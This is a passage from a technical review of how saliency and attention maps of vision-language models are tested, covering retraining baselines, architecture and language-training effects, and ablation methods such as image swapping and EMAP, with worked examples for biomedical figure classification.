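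The improvement in the maps is harder to interpret, because adding boxes could raise the correlation with human maps even if the model's preferences stayed the same. More boxes leave fewer of the 196 grid squares without a score, and the map can follow objects more closely.

When the question "What color is the floor?" was shuffled into "Is color floor what the?", the model still answered "brown". Its map had a correlation of 0.556 with the human map, compared with 0.548 for the original question. Across all the pairs, shuffling the words hardly changed the maps but lowered accuracy by 16 points. The model evidently used word order to answer some of the questions, but the image maps didn't show this.

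Sikarwar and Kreiman conclude that attention depends on particular words and little on grammar. When they removed one class of word at a time, removing nouns made the largest difference, followed by prepositions and pronouns. This fits a model that receives a list of boxes and selects those that match the nouns. It also suggests a weakness with scientific figures. In a caption for panel B, the noun "blot" may match boxes in several panels, and only the letter distinguishes them.

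Pairing each image with an unrelated question reduced the similarity to human maps, so the text influences the attention. Accuracy also dropped, but this is weaker evidence because a model that answers the new question will usually miss the original question's answer. For the photograph with the floor, asking "Is this singles or doubles?" lowered the correlation to 0.02, but the average correlation remained substantial. ViLBERT's maps for the unrelated questions resembled the human maps more than older models' maps for the original questions did.

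Those older models had no region proposals, and their correlations ranged from 0.246 to 0.264. ViLBERT's was 0.434 when given the right question, and the correlation between people was 0.618. Sikarwar and Kreiman attribute ViLBERT's lead to a better way of combining image and text. Some of the lead probably comes from the detector, because boxes around objects tend to cover the places where people look. Sikarwar and Kreiman give this explanation for ViLBERT's first layer, where the maps were already well above chance with very little input from the text.

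A map that gives every box equal attention would measure how much the boxes alone contribute to the correlation. The study's random baseline has a correlation of 0.000, which suggests that it scattered attention over the image rather than over the boxes. If equal attention produced a correlation of 0.3, for example, ViLBERT's weighting of the boxes would account for only the remaining 0.13.

### Experiments that would decide

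To test the MELINDA hypothesis, a researcher has to change the boxes but keep the figure and caption the same, so that the two explanations predict different results.

| Change | If the boxes draw the model | If boxes and map share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the boxes with random ones of the same sizes | the peak follows the new boxes, even onto unremarkable areas | the peak stays on the same edges and shapes |
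| Move a box from the wrong panel to the right one | the peak moves, and some wrong answers become right | the peak stays, and few answers change |
| Remove the box under the peak | the peak moves, more than when another box of the same size is removed | the peak stays |
| Train a patch-based model on the same data | fewer peaks in the places where the detector had put boxes | peaks in many of the same places |

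These predictions apply to a map that can show the area outside the boxes, such as Grad-CAM on the whole-image grid. An attention map would follow the boxes under either explanation. The researcher should run each test on successes as well as failures. The researcher should also retrain the model with the random boxes, because a model trained on good boxes may behave oddly when given bad ones.

Removing a box leaves its contents available to the model, because VL-BERT's whole-image feature still includes those pixels and other boxes may overlap them. Su and colleagues avoided this in pretraining by setting a hidden region's pixels to zero before computing any features. For the MELINDA hypothesis, however, the pixels should stay, because the suspicion concerns the box rather than its content.

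*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) proposes a general measure based on removing boxes. The model answers each question three times: with all the objects, with only those that annotators marked as relevant, and with only the irrelevant ones. It passes if its answer stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. The measure doesn't require a saliency map, but using it on MELINDA would require experts to mark the relevant panels first.

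Nobody appears to have run these tests on the MELINDA models, but researchers have swapped boxes in other models and measured accuracy. *VinVL* (2021), which introduced a stronger detector for joint models, combined boxes from one source with features from another and trained a model on each combination to answer questions about photographs. Two sets of boxes came from human outlines, one covering 80 classes of object and the other covering 171 classes, including background such as sky.

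| Source of the features | Human boxes, 80 classes | Human boxes, 171 classes | Older detector's boxes | VinVL's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older detector | 63.81% | 66.68% | 68.52% | 69.05% |
| VinVL | 65.60% | 68.13% | 70.25% | 71.34% |

The most accurately placed boxes gave the worst results, because they left out too much of the picture. Su and colleagues found the opposite when VL-BERT had to pick out the object a phrase describes. It was right 79.88% of the time with human-drawn boxes and 71.60% with a detector's boxes. Tight boxes around familiar objects help if the answer is one of those objects, but can hurt if the question concerns anything else, as questions about biomedical figures nearly always do.

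The choice of boxes therefore affects what a joint model can get right, which makes the MELINDA hypothesis more plausible. But in VinVL, changing only the older system's features added 1.7 points, while changing only its boxes added 0.5. A joint model may therefore fail on a blot even with a box in the right place, because its features can't distinguish one blot from another.

Comparisons with patch-based models are the hardest to make fair. Geigle and colleagues connected region, grid and patch encoders to the same kind of transformer. Regions did best on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, scoring 55.3% against 51.5% for the grid and 51.6% for patches. The grid did best at matching photographs with captions. Because the encoders had learned from different data, Geigle and colleagues don't attribute these differences to the shape of the tokens. *A Comparison of Pre-trained Vision-and-Language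 Models for Multimodal Representation Learning* (2020) tested three detector-based models and one without a detector on the same chest X-rays and reports. A program had extracted the labels from the reports, so a model could do well from the text alone, and the scores are weak evidence about the detectors' boxes.

*In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering* (2020) took grid features from the same detector layer that normally supplies region features, and found that they performed about as well. A researcher could train two joint models on MELINDA, one with region features from boxes and one with these grid features, and compare their maps. This design would be cleaner because both models would have the same pretraining, so a difference in where the maps peak would be much easier to attribute to the boxes.

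### What changed when models dropped detectors

Patch-based models receive the entire image, so the parts they can attend to don't depend on a fixed list of object classes. Attention can fall on a blank margin or half a letter, so the design no longer guarantees that a peak will land on an object. Overlapping boxes also no longer create peaks in the map. These problems return if a system first crops the image to a few selected areas and gives the model only those.

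Training on everyday photographs remains an issue. ViLT, the early patch-based model, started from the weights of a network trained to classify photographs, so a model like it may still respond to a blot in ways that suit photographs, although no box will show this. Saliency maps can still highlight edges and contrast, which also draw the checker's eye. A reader who sees only the failures lacks a base rate, whether the overlay shows boxes, panels or an expert's outlines.

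Dropping the detector also introduced a limit on resolution. Kim and colleagues shrank images to 384 pixels on the shorter side, compared with 800 in detector-based models, which leaves about a quarter as many pixels. A panel letter that takes up 2% of the figure's height would be 16 pixels tall at the larger size and fewer than 8 at the smaller one, about a quarter of the height of a ViLT patch. A patch-based model may therefore attend to the right patch and still be unable to identify the letter in it.

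## How far maps differ with the seed, the architecture and language training

Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random seeds, give somewhat different saliency maps for the same picture. The size of that difference is the retraining baseline. A difference between an image-only model and a joint model is little evidence that the caption changed the map unless it exceeds this baseline. Wu and colleagues compared one model of each kind, so the MELINDA study has no such baseline.

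To use the baseline, a researcher trains several copies of each kind of model and measures how similar their maps are for the same test items, for example with a rank correlation:

excess difference = (S_image + S_joint) / 2 − S_between

S_image is the average similarity between two image-only copies, S_joint is the same average for two joint copies, and S_between is the average for an image-only copy and a joint copy. Suppose S_image is 0.60, S_joint is 0.70 and S_between is 0.55. Copies of the same kind then have an average similarity of 0.65, so the excess disagreement between the two kinds is 0.10. A researcher who trained one model of each kind would find only the 0.55, which looks like a large disagreement without the 0.65 for comparison.

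For a single number such as the effective fraction, the researcher can compare averages directly. If three image-only copies have effective fractions of 30%, 38% and 46%, and three joint copies have 25%, 33% and 41%, the joint maps are 5 points tighter on average, but retraining alone changes the effective fraction by up to 16 points.

### Retraining the same network

The smallest change is to retrain only the end of a network. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) froze six convolutional networks already trained on photographs and trained a small final part for each to predict how authentic AI-generated images had seemed to people. They did this ten times per network, with new starting weights and a new division of the images each time, and compared the ten Grad-CAM maps of each image.

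| Network | Correlation between maps | Overlap of the top 5% of pixels | Correlation between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The overlap is the number of pixels in the top 5% of both maps, divided by the number in the top 5% of at least one. An overlap of 0.41 means that the two maps share about 58% of their brightest pixels. DenseNet161's copies were almost as consistent in their predictions as ResNet152's, but the brightest areas of their maps overlapped far less, so the stability of the maps can't be inferred from the stability of the predictions.

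These figures probably understate the baseline for a fully retrained network. The frozen layers gave every copy the same activations, so the maps could differ only in Grad-CAM's channel weights and in which channels Re Depaolini and Hasson removed because they didn't help that copy's predictions.

A repeatable map can still come from a model that uses the wrong information. VGG16's maps had the highest overlap in the table, but both VGG networks had mainly learned to predict an image's technical quality, which people's authenticity ratings closely follow. Their predictions correlated with the authenticity ratings at about 0.55, but almost no correlation remained after Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part that quality explains.

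In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) retrained whole networks on two collections of chest X-rays, one for detecting pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one for detecting pneumonia. For each collection, they trained two copies of InceptionV3 and one of DenseNet121, both convolutional networks, starting from weights learned on photographs. The two InceptionV3 copies performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.907 for pneumothorax and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia.

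The researchers drew maps with eight methods and compared them using structural similarity, an index that combines brightness, contrast and structure. It is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. They also measured the similarity between one network's maps of different X-rays. They intended that score for a randomisation test, but it is a useful baseline here because two maps of the same X-ray should resemble each other more than maps of two different X-rays.

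The table shows three of the eight methods. XRAI, the most repeatable, adds up gradient-based scores within whole regions of the image.

| Maps compared | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax: same X-ray, two copies of InceptionV3 | 0.176 | below 0.5 | 0.643 |
| Pneumothorax: same X-ray, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | above 0.176 | below 0.5 | 0.487 |
| Pneumothorax: different X-rays, one copy | 0.314 | 0.435 | 0.631 |
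| Pneumonia: same X-ray, two copies of InceptionV3 | 0.270 | above 0.5 | 0.836 |
| Pneumonia: same X-ray, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | 0.184 | above 0.5 | 0.754 |
| Pneumonia: different X-rays, one copy | 0.315 | 0.542 | 0.646 |

SmoothGrad did very badly. Two copies of the network gave less similar maps for the same X-ray than one copy gave for two different X-rays, so the maps in this experiment depended more on the copy than on the patient. Each copy may add its own fine speckle to all its maps, which would raise their structural similarity to one another.

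Arun and colleagues treat 0.5 as the minimum for an acceptable map because it is the midpoint of the scale. By that standard, Grad-CAM fails for pneumothorax and passes for pneumonia. But Grad-CAM maps of different pneumonia X-rays already have a similarity of 0.542, so a score just above 0.5 would mean little. Similarly, XRAI's 0.643 for pneumothorax is only slightly above the 0.631 for different X-rays.

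The methods' scores aren't fully comparable. Grad-CAM enlarges a 10×10 grid, so a change in one cell alters a large patch of the final map, while SmoothGrad scores each pixel separately. The study also has only one pair of copies per disease. Its margins of error describe how much the similarity varies between X-rays, so they don't show whether a third copy would have agreed better or worse with the first two.

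### A hundred copies

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks each. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that perform a task equally well. For images, they used ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on the standard datasets Fashion-MNIST (tiny greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

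The researchers used four pools of networks to separate the kinds of randomness in training. Networks in the first pool differed only in their starting weights, those in the second only in the order of their training images, and those in the third only in dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. In the fourth pool, all three varied, as they do in ordinary training.

The networks in each pool were almost equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, every pool's average accuracy was between 85.7% and 86.8%, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. Yet for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two networks of similar accuracy predicted different classes. For Fashion-MNIST, the share was usually below 20%. These shares include images on which only one of the many networks differed from the rest, so two particular networks would disagree much less often.

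Apicella and colleagues compared maps only between pairs of networks that predicted the same class for an image, since maps for different predictions might differ for that reason alone. They made the maps from plain gradients and integrated gradients, by covering parts of the image, and by passing relevance back through the layers. They then measured what share of the highest-scoring input values the two maps had in common.

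Networks that gave the same answer still differed in which parts of the input scored highest. In a parallel experiment on tables of numbers, varying the starting weights generally changed the maps more than varying the data order or the dropout did. On images, it mattered less which of these was varied. The image maps also overlapped about as much among networks within 0.1 percentage points of the best accuracy as among those within 3 points.

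Two random selections of 10% of an input's values share a tenth of their members on average, whether the input is an image or a small table. This counts against Apicella and colleagues' suggestion that maps of images may overlap more by accident because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values, compared with a handful in a small table. Real image maps may still overlap by more than 10% without agreeing about a particular image, because objects are usually near the centre.

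Coarser measurements can be more stable than individual pixel values. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) acknowledges that maps vary with the training seed, but finds that correlations computed from image-region scores stay much the same across seeds for two convolutional networks. For a biomedical figure, it may therefore be better to compare each panel's share of the total saliency than to compare maps pixel by pixel.

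### Changing the architecture

On the pneumonia X-rays, all eight methods gave less similar maps for InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 than for two copies of InceptionV3. For pneumothorax, five methods followed the same pattern, but SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of integrated gradients gave more similar maps across the two architectures than across the two copies. Grad-CAM showed no clear difference. For some methods, then, retraining changed the maps about as much as switching architectures did.

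*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) had found a similar ranking of the methods using rank correlation on the pneumonia X-rays, a different measure. Grad-CAM's maps were the most alike across the two architectures, and those of SmoothGrad and its integrated-gradients version were the least alike. The X-ray results don't transfer directly to MELINDA's SmoothGrad maps, which cover words, but they are a reason to measure the baseline for those maps too.

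InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 are rather similar. Both are convolutional networks, and both give Grad-CAM a 10×10 grid. Re Depaolini and Hasson studied six networks that differ more from one another. They also separated the effect of the architecture from that of the seed more cleanly, by averaging each network's ten maps before comparing networks, which removes much of the random variation between copies.

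Even so, the averaged maps agreed much less between networks than single maps did between copies of one network. The Grad-CAM maps of the four networks other than VGG had low to moderate correlations with each other, and the VGG maps differed from those of the other four. When the researchers covered small squares of the image and measured the change in the prediction, the correlations between networks were close to zero on average, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. Noise in pixel-by-pixel scores lowers such correlations, but the Grad-CAM maps, which are smooth, also differed between networks.

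The agreement also varied greatly from image to image, so someone could easily pick a few examples that make two architectures look nearly identical or completely different.

In MELINDA, the move from ResNet-101 to VL-BERT is a larger change of architecture than any in these studies, because VL-BERT adds a transformer and an object detector. VL-BERT's maps would very likely have differed from ResNet-101's even without captions.

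### Training with language

Some comparisons keep the architecture the same and change only the training. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 12 heads and working on 14×14 patches. One learned from class labels and another, CLIP, from captions. The other four learned from images alone. DINO and MoCo-v3 were trained to recognise altered versions of the same image, and MAE and BEiT to fill in missing parts.

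The researchers averaged each head's attention over 5,000 photographs. The late layers of DINO and MoCo-v3 showed the usual blob near the centre. CLIP's late layers instead showed a few scattered bright patches, in a pattern that recurred across heads and layers and had no apparent relation to the scene.

The model trained on class labels had the same kind of scattered attention pattern as CLIP, even though it had never received a caption. A study of only DINO and CLIP might therefore have misattributed the pattern to learning from language. CLIP and the label-trained model were both trained on a target supplied with the image, whether a sentence or a label. Walmer and colleagues suspect that the late layers of these two models have finished analysing the scene and are computing the final output. The scattered patches that receive attention are probably related to the artefact patches that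 registers remove.

Walmer and colleagues also measured how well the attention matched the outlines of objects. They kept the patches that held 60% of each head's attention and used the best-matching head in each layer. The overlap with the objects levelled off between the third and sixth layers in all six models, then fell in the label-trained model and in CLIP at about the depth where the scattered patterns began. The six models were much closer in the early and middle layers than in the later ones, so a comparison of CLIP and DINO can show a small or large difference depending on the layer.

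The maps also depended on which tokens the researchers used. The scattered maps come from the classification token. When Walmer and colleagues instead averaged the attention of all the patch tokens, CLIP's last-layer attention overlapped much more with the objects.

*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) found an even larger contrast in maps made by another method, patch decoding. A vision transformer normally applies its final classification step to the classification token. Patch decoding applies it to every patch token, which gives each patch a score for a class such as "elephant". For CLIP, the score is the similarity between the patch and a sentence such as "a photo of an elephant".

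The researchers counted how often the object's patches scored higher on average than the background's. The object scored higher in 98.4% of images for a standard transformer trained on class labels, but in only 2.0% for a CLIP model of the same size. In the CLIP maps, the background is bright and the elephant is dark. The figures for the other models trained to match images with captions were also low, from 1.5% to 22.5%.

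Language isn't necessary for the reversal, however. Schaffer and colleagues found it in several image-only classifiers as well:

| Image-only classifier | Images where the object outscored the background |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ordinary training | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with a different optimisation method | 6.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| DeiT-S/16, a smaller version | 1.4% |

The first two have the same architecture. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the optimisation method in the second row, favours solutions whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. These classifiers were accurate despite their reversed maps.

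To find out what causes the reversal, Schaffer and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial images, each with a small patterned square on a background of noise. The relative strength of the square and the noise had the largest effect on whether the maps were normal or reversed. But networks with identical data and settings sometimes produced opposite maps when only the training seed differed. If a study compares one image-only model with one joint model, a difference between their maps could therefore be due to the seed.

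They also proved that two networks can produce the same outputs for every image and have opposite maps. In a simplified example of how this can happen, four patches hold evidence of 5, 1, 1 and 1 for a class, and the object is in the first patch. Attention adds up the evidence, and the network adds the total, 8, to every token. The patch tokens also keep their own evidence, while the classification token starts with none.

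| | Classification token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total added with a plus sign, final step keeps the sign | 8 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Total added with a minus sign, final step reverses the sign | 8 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 1 = 7 |

The answer comes from the classification token, which gives 8 in both networks. The object scores highest in the first network and lowest in the second. Training rewards only the answer, so it favors neither network.

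The proof is for a network with one attention layer. Schaffer and colleagues tested only patch decoding and left gradient-based maps such as Grad-CAM to future research. For patch decoding, two models' maps can differ even when the models compute the same thing.

All the public models in these comparisons also differ in their training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, point out that the original CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and DINO from 1.28 million images. They therefore trained both from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and the same number of passes through the data. CLIP also received the captions.

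The two encoders were about equally good at general classification. A simple classifier trained on their features reached 65.8% on ImageNet with CLIP and 66.4% with DINO. CLIP was much better at telling similar things apart, scoring 74.7% to DINO's 54.1% on car models and 52.3% to DINO's 43.0% on bird species.

Liu and colleagues compared features, not saliency maps. They searched for pairs of images that CLIP represented as very similar and DINO as quite different, or the reverse. The pairs CLIP grouped together tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same written text, while DINO's tended to share colours and visual style. This suggests that captions change which properties of an image a model retains, but it doesn't show which areas of the image either model relies on.

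They also built two versions of LLaVA, one with CLIP as the encoder and one with DINO, and trained them identically. The two did about equally well on most tasks, including questions about documents and charts. But on questions that require reading text in an image, the CLIP version scored 47.5% and the DINO version 40.0%. A joint model whose encoder learned from captions may therefore be better at finding a panel letter such as "B" in a biomedical figure, even before it reads the figure's caption.

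The two encoders would be well suited to a comparison of saliency maps, though not perfectly, because they differ in training task as well as in language. CLIP learns by matching each image with its caption, while DINO learns by giving similar representations to different crops of one image. Kibria and Lafond's bird experiment, which compared training on labels with training on descriptions and used three seeds, is still the closest thing to a controlled test of maps.

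### A captioning model and a text-only model

Fewer studies compare attention to words. In *How Vision Affects Language*, Ilinykh and Dobnik (2021) compared the part of an image-captioning model that processes words with distilgpt-2, a small text-only language model. The captioning model receives up to 36 detected objects and writes a caption one word at a time. In each layer, a word attends first to the words before it and then, separately, to the objects. Ilinykh and Dobnik studied the attention to earlier words, running distilgpt-2 on the captions that the captioning model wrote.

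In the examples Ilinykh and Dobnik show, distilgpt-2 mostly attends to the last few words, while the captioning model keeps its attention on a noun until the next object appears in the caption. In one caption, it attends to "lamp" through the words "and a bunch of", then moves to "oranges". They conclude that the image has influenced how the captioning model processes words, although this attention step has no direct access to the image.

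They also measured how much of each head's attention goes to nouns. In the captioning model, 33 of the 48 heads gave nouns more than 30%, and 17 gave more than 40%. These figures should also be compared with a baseline. In "a plate with a sandwich and a salad", three of the eight words are nouns. If every word divided its attention equally between itself and the words before it, the nouns would get 31%, so a head at 30% may have no preference for nouns. The paper gives no such figures for distilgpt-2, so its comparison of the two models' noun attention relies on the examples.

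#### What the entropy scores measure

For a numerical comparison, Ilinykh and Dobnik calculated an entropy for each head. Most of the captioning model's heads had low scores, with some higher ones in the first layers. Many of distilgpt-2's heads had high scores, especially in the deeper layers. It would be natural to read this as evidence that the model with access to images has more focused attention. But their formula doesn't measure focus in the usual sense:

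Ent(word j) = −Σ α(i, j) ln α(i, j), added up over i

Here α(i, j) is the attention that word i gives to word j. The usual entropy sums over all the words that a given word attends to, and measures how widely that word spreads its attention. This formula instead sums over all the words that attend to a given word. Those weights don't have to add up to one, so the result isn't the entropy of a distribution.

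Suppose four words attend to "plate":

| Attention that each of the four words gives to "plate" | Score for "plate" |
|---|---|
| all of it | 0 |
| half | 1.39 |
| a quarter | 1.39 |
| none | 0 |

The score is the same whether the words give "plate" half their attention or a quarter, and it is zero whether they give it all their attention or none. Ilinykh and Dobnik can therefore be right to describe high-entropy heads as concentrating on particular nouns in the captioning model and as dispersed in distilgpt-2, but the scores can't show which model is more focused.

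#### Noun frequency

Captions contain many nouns, so the captioning model might attend to nouns simply because they are common. Ilinykh and Dobnik tested this by correlating how often nouns occur with how much attention they receive. The correlation was 0.49 (p = 0.056) for the captioning model and 0.60 (p = 0.014) for distilgpt-2. Because only the second p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold, they conclude that frequency affects the captioning model's attention less, which they take as support for an influence of the image.

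The two correlations are too close for that conclusion. The p-values imply that each is based on about 16 data points. With so few, the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.79 for the captioning model and from 0.15 to 0.84 for distilgpt-2. A standard test for the difference between two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.7. (The test assumes independent samples, which isn't quite true here, but the gap is so small that this hardly matters.)

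#### What else differed

Several other differences could explain why the captioning model attends to nouns.

| | Captioning model | distilgpt-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | image captions | web pages |
| Heads | 6 layers of 8 | 6 layers of 12 |
| Later training | rewards for whole captions | none reported |
| Captions used in the test | its own | another model's |
| Access to the image | yes | no |

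The training text probably matters most. Captions are short and consist mostly of objects and their relations, so a text-only model trained on captions might also learn to keep track of the current noun. To test this, one could train the same captioning model on blank images and look for the same pattern.

A quicker test would be to give the existing model the same caption with a different photograph. In the first layer, the attention between words can't change, because no information from the image has reached the words yet, so any preference for nouns there must come from training. In later layers, the words have already attended to the objects, so a change in the attention between words would be a direct effect of the image.

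### A fair comparison

A researcher can isolate the effect of a second input by training one architecture several times, such as a transformer that receives image patches and caption words together, and hiding an input in some of the runs. All runs would start task training from the same weights and use the same training items and schedule. The researcher would hide the input during training as well as testing, because a model that has always received captions may behave strangely without one.

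For the biomedical figures, the versions could be:

| Version | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only | figure | placeholder tokens |
| Text-only | blank image | caption |
| Joint | figure | caption |
| Mismatched | figure | caption from a random other figure |
| Panel letter | figure | only the letter of the relevant panel |

The number of placeholders should be constant, so that the image-only version can't learn anything from caption length. The mismatched version tests whether words in the input change the image maps even when the words are useless. The panel-letter version adds only the letter of the panel the label refers to, which the original image-only model lacked.

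Every version needs several seeds. A simple test of the excess difference is to shuffle the copies between the two groups and count how often a random grouping gives an excess at least as large as the real one. Three image-only copies and three joint copies can be divided into two groups in only 10 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. With four copies of each, there are 35 groupings and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03. With five, there are 126 and it is below 0.01. Five versions with five seeds each would take 25 training runs, which is feasible for a dataset as small as MELINDA.

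Apicella and colleagues recommend recording separate seeds for the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout. The researcher could use the same five sets of seeds for every version, so that the first image-only copy and the first joint copy get the training items in the same order. This removes one source of random variation from the comparison. If the starting weights come from pretraining on images and captions, the image-only version isn't really image-only, even if it never receives a caption during this training. Starting from such weights tests what the current caption adds. To test what learning from language adds, the researcher would also have to repeat the pretraining without text.

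The researcher should choose the saliency method, layer and output score before looking at any maps, and use the same ones for all versions. The main measurements could be the share of each map's total that falls in the relevant panel and the effective fraction. Comparing one copy's maps of different figures, as Arun and colleagues did with X-rays, would also help. If two copies' maps of the same figure are no more alike than one copy's maps of different figures, the method is too unstable for the comparison.

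The main analysis should follow Apicella and colleagues and cover only test items for which the compared models give the same label. This leaves out the items where the caption changed the answer, which may be the most interesting. The researcher can report those items separately, with maps for the same label from both models.

The panel-letter version would then help explain any remaining difference. If its maps are as concentrated on the correct panel as the joint model's, the caption affected the image maps mainly by identifying the panel. If the joint model's maps are still clearly different, the rest of the caption must also have affected them.

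## Removing the image or the text to test what a model uses

Ablation tests whether a model's answer depends on the image at all, and whether it depends on the areas highlighted in the model's image maps. It involves removing, masking or replacing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. The erasure test is one form of ablation. Retraining can show whether a caption changes the maps, but it can't test either kind of dependence.

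### How to remove an input

The simplest method is to replace the whole image with a black rectangle and keep the caption. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model that still picks the correct option when the image is entirely black.

If the answer does change, the result is harder to interpret. A model trained on real figures has probably never received a black rectangle, so its score may fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because information is missing. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, tried to avoid this problem by replacing the features of each image region with the average over their evaluation data. The average contains almost no information about the particular image, but its values stay within the normal range. The averaged features may still form a combination that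 no real region would produce.

A researcher can also swap in a figure from another test item. *Perceptual Score* (2021) turns this into a measure:

perceptual score of the image = accuracy with the real images − average accuracy with swapped images

Each swapped figure is realistic, but its pairing with the caption is not, because the caption describes a different figure. *SHAPE* (2022) adds that swaps within a class and swaps between classes can have opposite effects that cancel out when averaged. This would matter for MELINDA, where one coarse interaction label covers 64% of the test set. A random swap would often bring in a figure with the same label, so accuracy might hardly fall even if the model relied heavily on figures. Reporting the two kinds of swap separately avoids this problem.

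To test whether a model uses a region, a researcher can mask it, but in a detector-based model other boxes may contain the same pixels. Suppose a blot covers 4% of a figure and lies inside a box around the whole panel, which covers 25%. The usual measure of overlap divides the shared area by the combined area, which gives 4/25, or 0.16. A rule that masks boxes with an overlap above 0.4 would leave the panel box unmasked, so the model would still receive the blot. Frank and colleagues instead divide the shared area by the area of the target, which gives an overlap of 1, so the rule masks the panel box too. A good control is to mask an area of the same size elsewhere in the figure, since any mask may disturb the model somewhat.

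To remove a word, researchers usually replace it with the mask token that many language models are trained with. Masking one word at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If either "immunoprecipitated" or "antibodies" is enough to support the prediction, researchers have to mask both to see that the model depends on them.

Training a new model without the image or text avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. But this tests whether the missing information is useful for the task, not whether the original model used it.

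### Words without the image, regions without the text

Frank and colleagues applied ablation to five joint models: LXMERT, ViLBERT, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. All five started from the same language model and had the same training on captioned images. The test data were 1,000 photographs with five captions each. People had linked phrases in the captions to objects in the photographs, producing 14,433 links.

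In one task, the model predicted the masked words of a phrase such as "girl" with the image intact, missing the matching object, or removed entirely. In the other, it predicted the object class of a masked image region with the caption intact, missing the matching phrase, or removed entirely.

| Prediction | Input removed | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words | whole image | up to 25% |
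| Class of a masked region | matching phrase | 0.5% to 3% |
| Class of a masked region | whole caption | 1% to 10% |

The models used the image to predict words much more than they used words to predict image regions. The two tasks have different error measures, so 25% and 10% aren't directly comparable, but removing the matching phrase had little effect even though the phrase often names the object. Results varied little across ten training seeds.

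Frank and colleagues found that removing only the matching object hurt word prediction much less than removing the whole image. This was partly because overlapping boxes leaked information about the object, as removing it hurt prediction more when they masked those boxes more aggressively. VL-BERT, the joint model in the MELINDA maps, behaved differently from the other four models, and they do not explain why.

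Frank and colleagues then looked for the cause of the imbalance. Changing the training objective, the starting weights, the order of training and the masking of overlapping boxes made no real difference. They mainly suspect the object detector that supplied the class labels for training. On 10,159 examples where the phrase contained one of the detector's class names, its top label matched that name only 38% of the time. A caption that says "girl" is little help in predicting a label that is often wrong, so the models may never have learned to use the text. The models still ignored the text when scored against the correct names.

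The study also shows why a text-only model is a poor substitute for a joint model with its image removed. A text-only model trained on the same captions predicted the masked words less accurately than the joint models did with images, but more accurately than they did without images. Apparently the joint models had come to rely on the image, or the average features still interfered with their predictions.

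### Removing the interaction but keeping both inputs

A joint model can use both inputs while processing each independently. It might add a score from the caption to a score from the figure, as two separate unimodal models could. Adding scores is not enough to match the letter "B" in the caption to the correct panel, because the meaning of the letter depends on the figure.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced a way to separate the two, called empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP). They run the model on every combination of a text and an image in the test set, including combinations that don't belong together. The new score for a pair is:

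EMAP(t, v) = average score of text t over all images + average score of image v over all texts − overall average

Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a text score and an image score comes closer to the model's own scores, as measured by squared error. (One equation in the paper adds the overall average, but the algorithm and the proof subtract it.)

Suppose a test set has two figures and two captions. Each figure has a blot in one panel and a microscope image in the other. One caption is about panel A and the other is about panel B. A positive score means "affinity chromatography", which is correct when the caption refers to the panel with the blot.

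| Caption | Figure | Model's score | Caption average | Figure average | EMAP score | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | blot in A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | + |
| Panel A | blot in B | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | − |
| Panel B | blot in A | −3 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | − |
| Panel B | blot in B | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | + |

The overall average is 0.5, so the first EMAP score is 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. The model gets all four pairs right, but its EMAP gets only two, the number expected from guessing. The model's success here depends entirely on combining caption and figure.

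Hessel and Lee tested LXMERT on VQA 2.0 and GQA, two sets of questions about photographs designed to require both image and text. When they kept only the additive part of the model, which excludes interactions between image and text, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. The additive part still contained useful information, since always giving the most common answer scored 23.4% and 18.1%.

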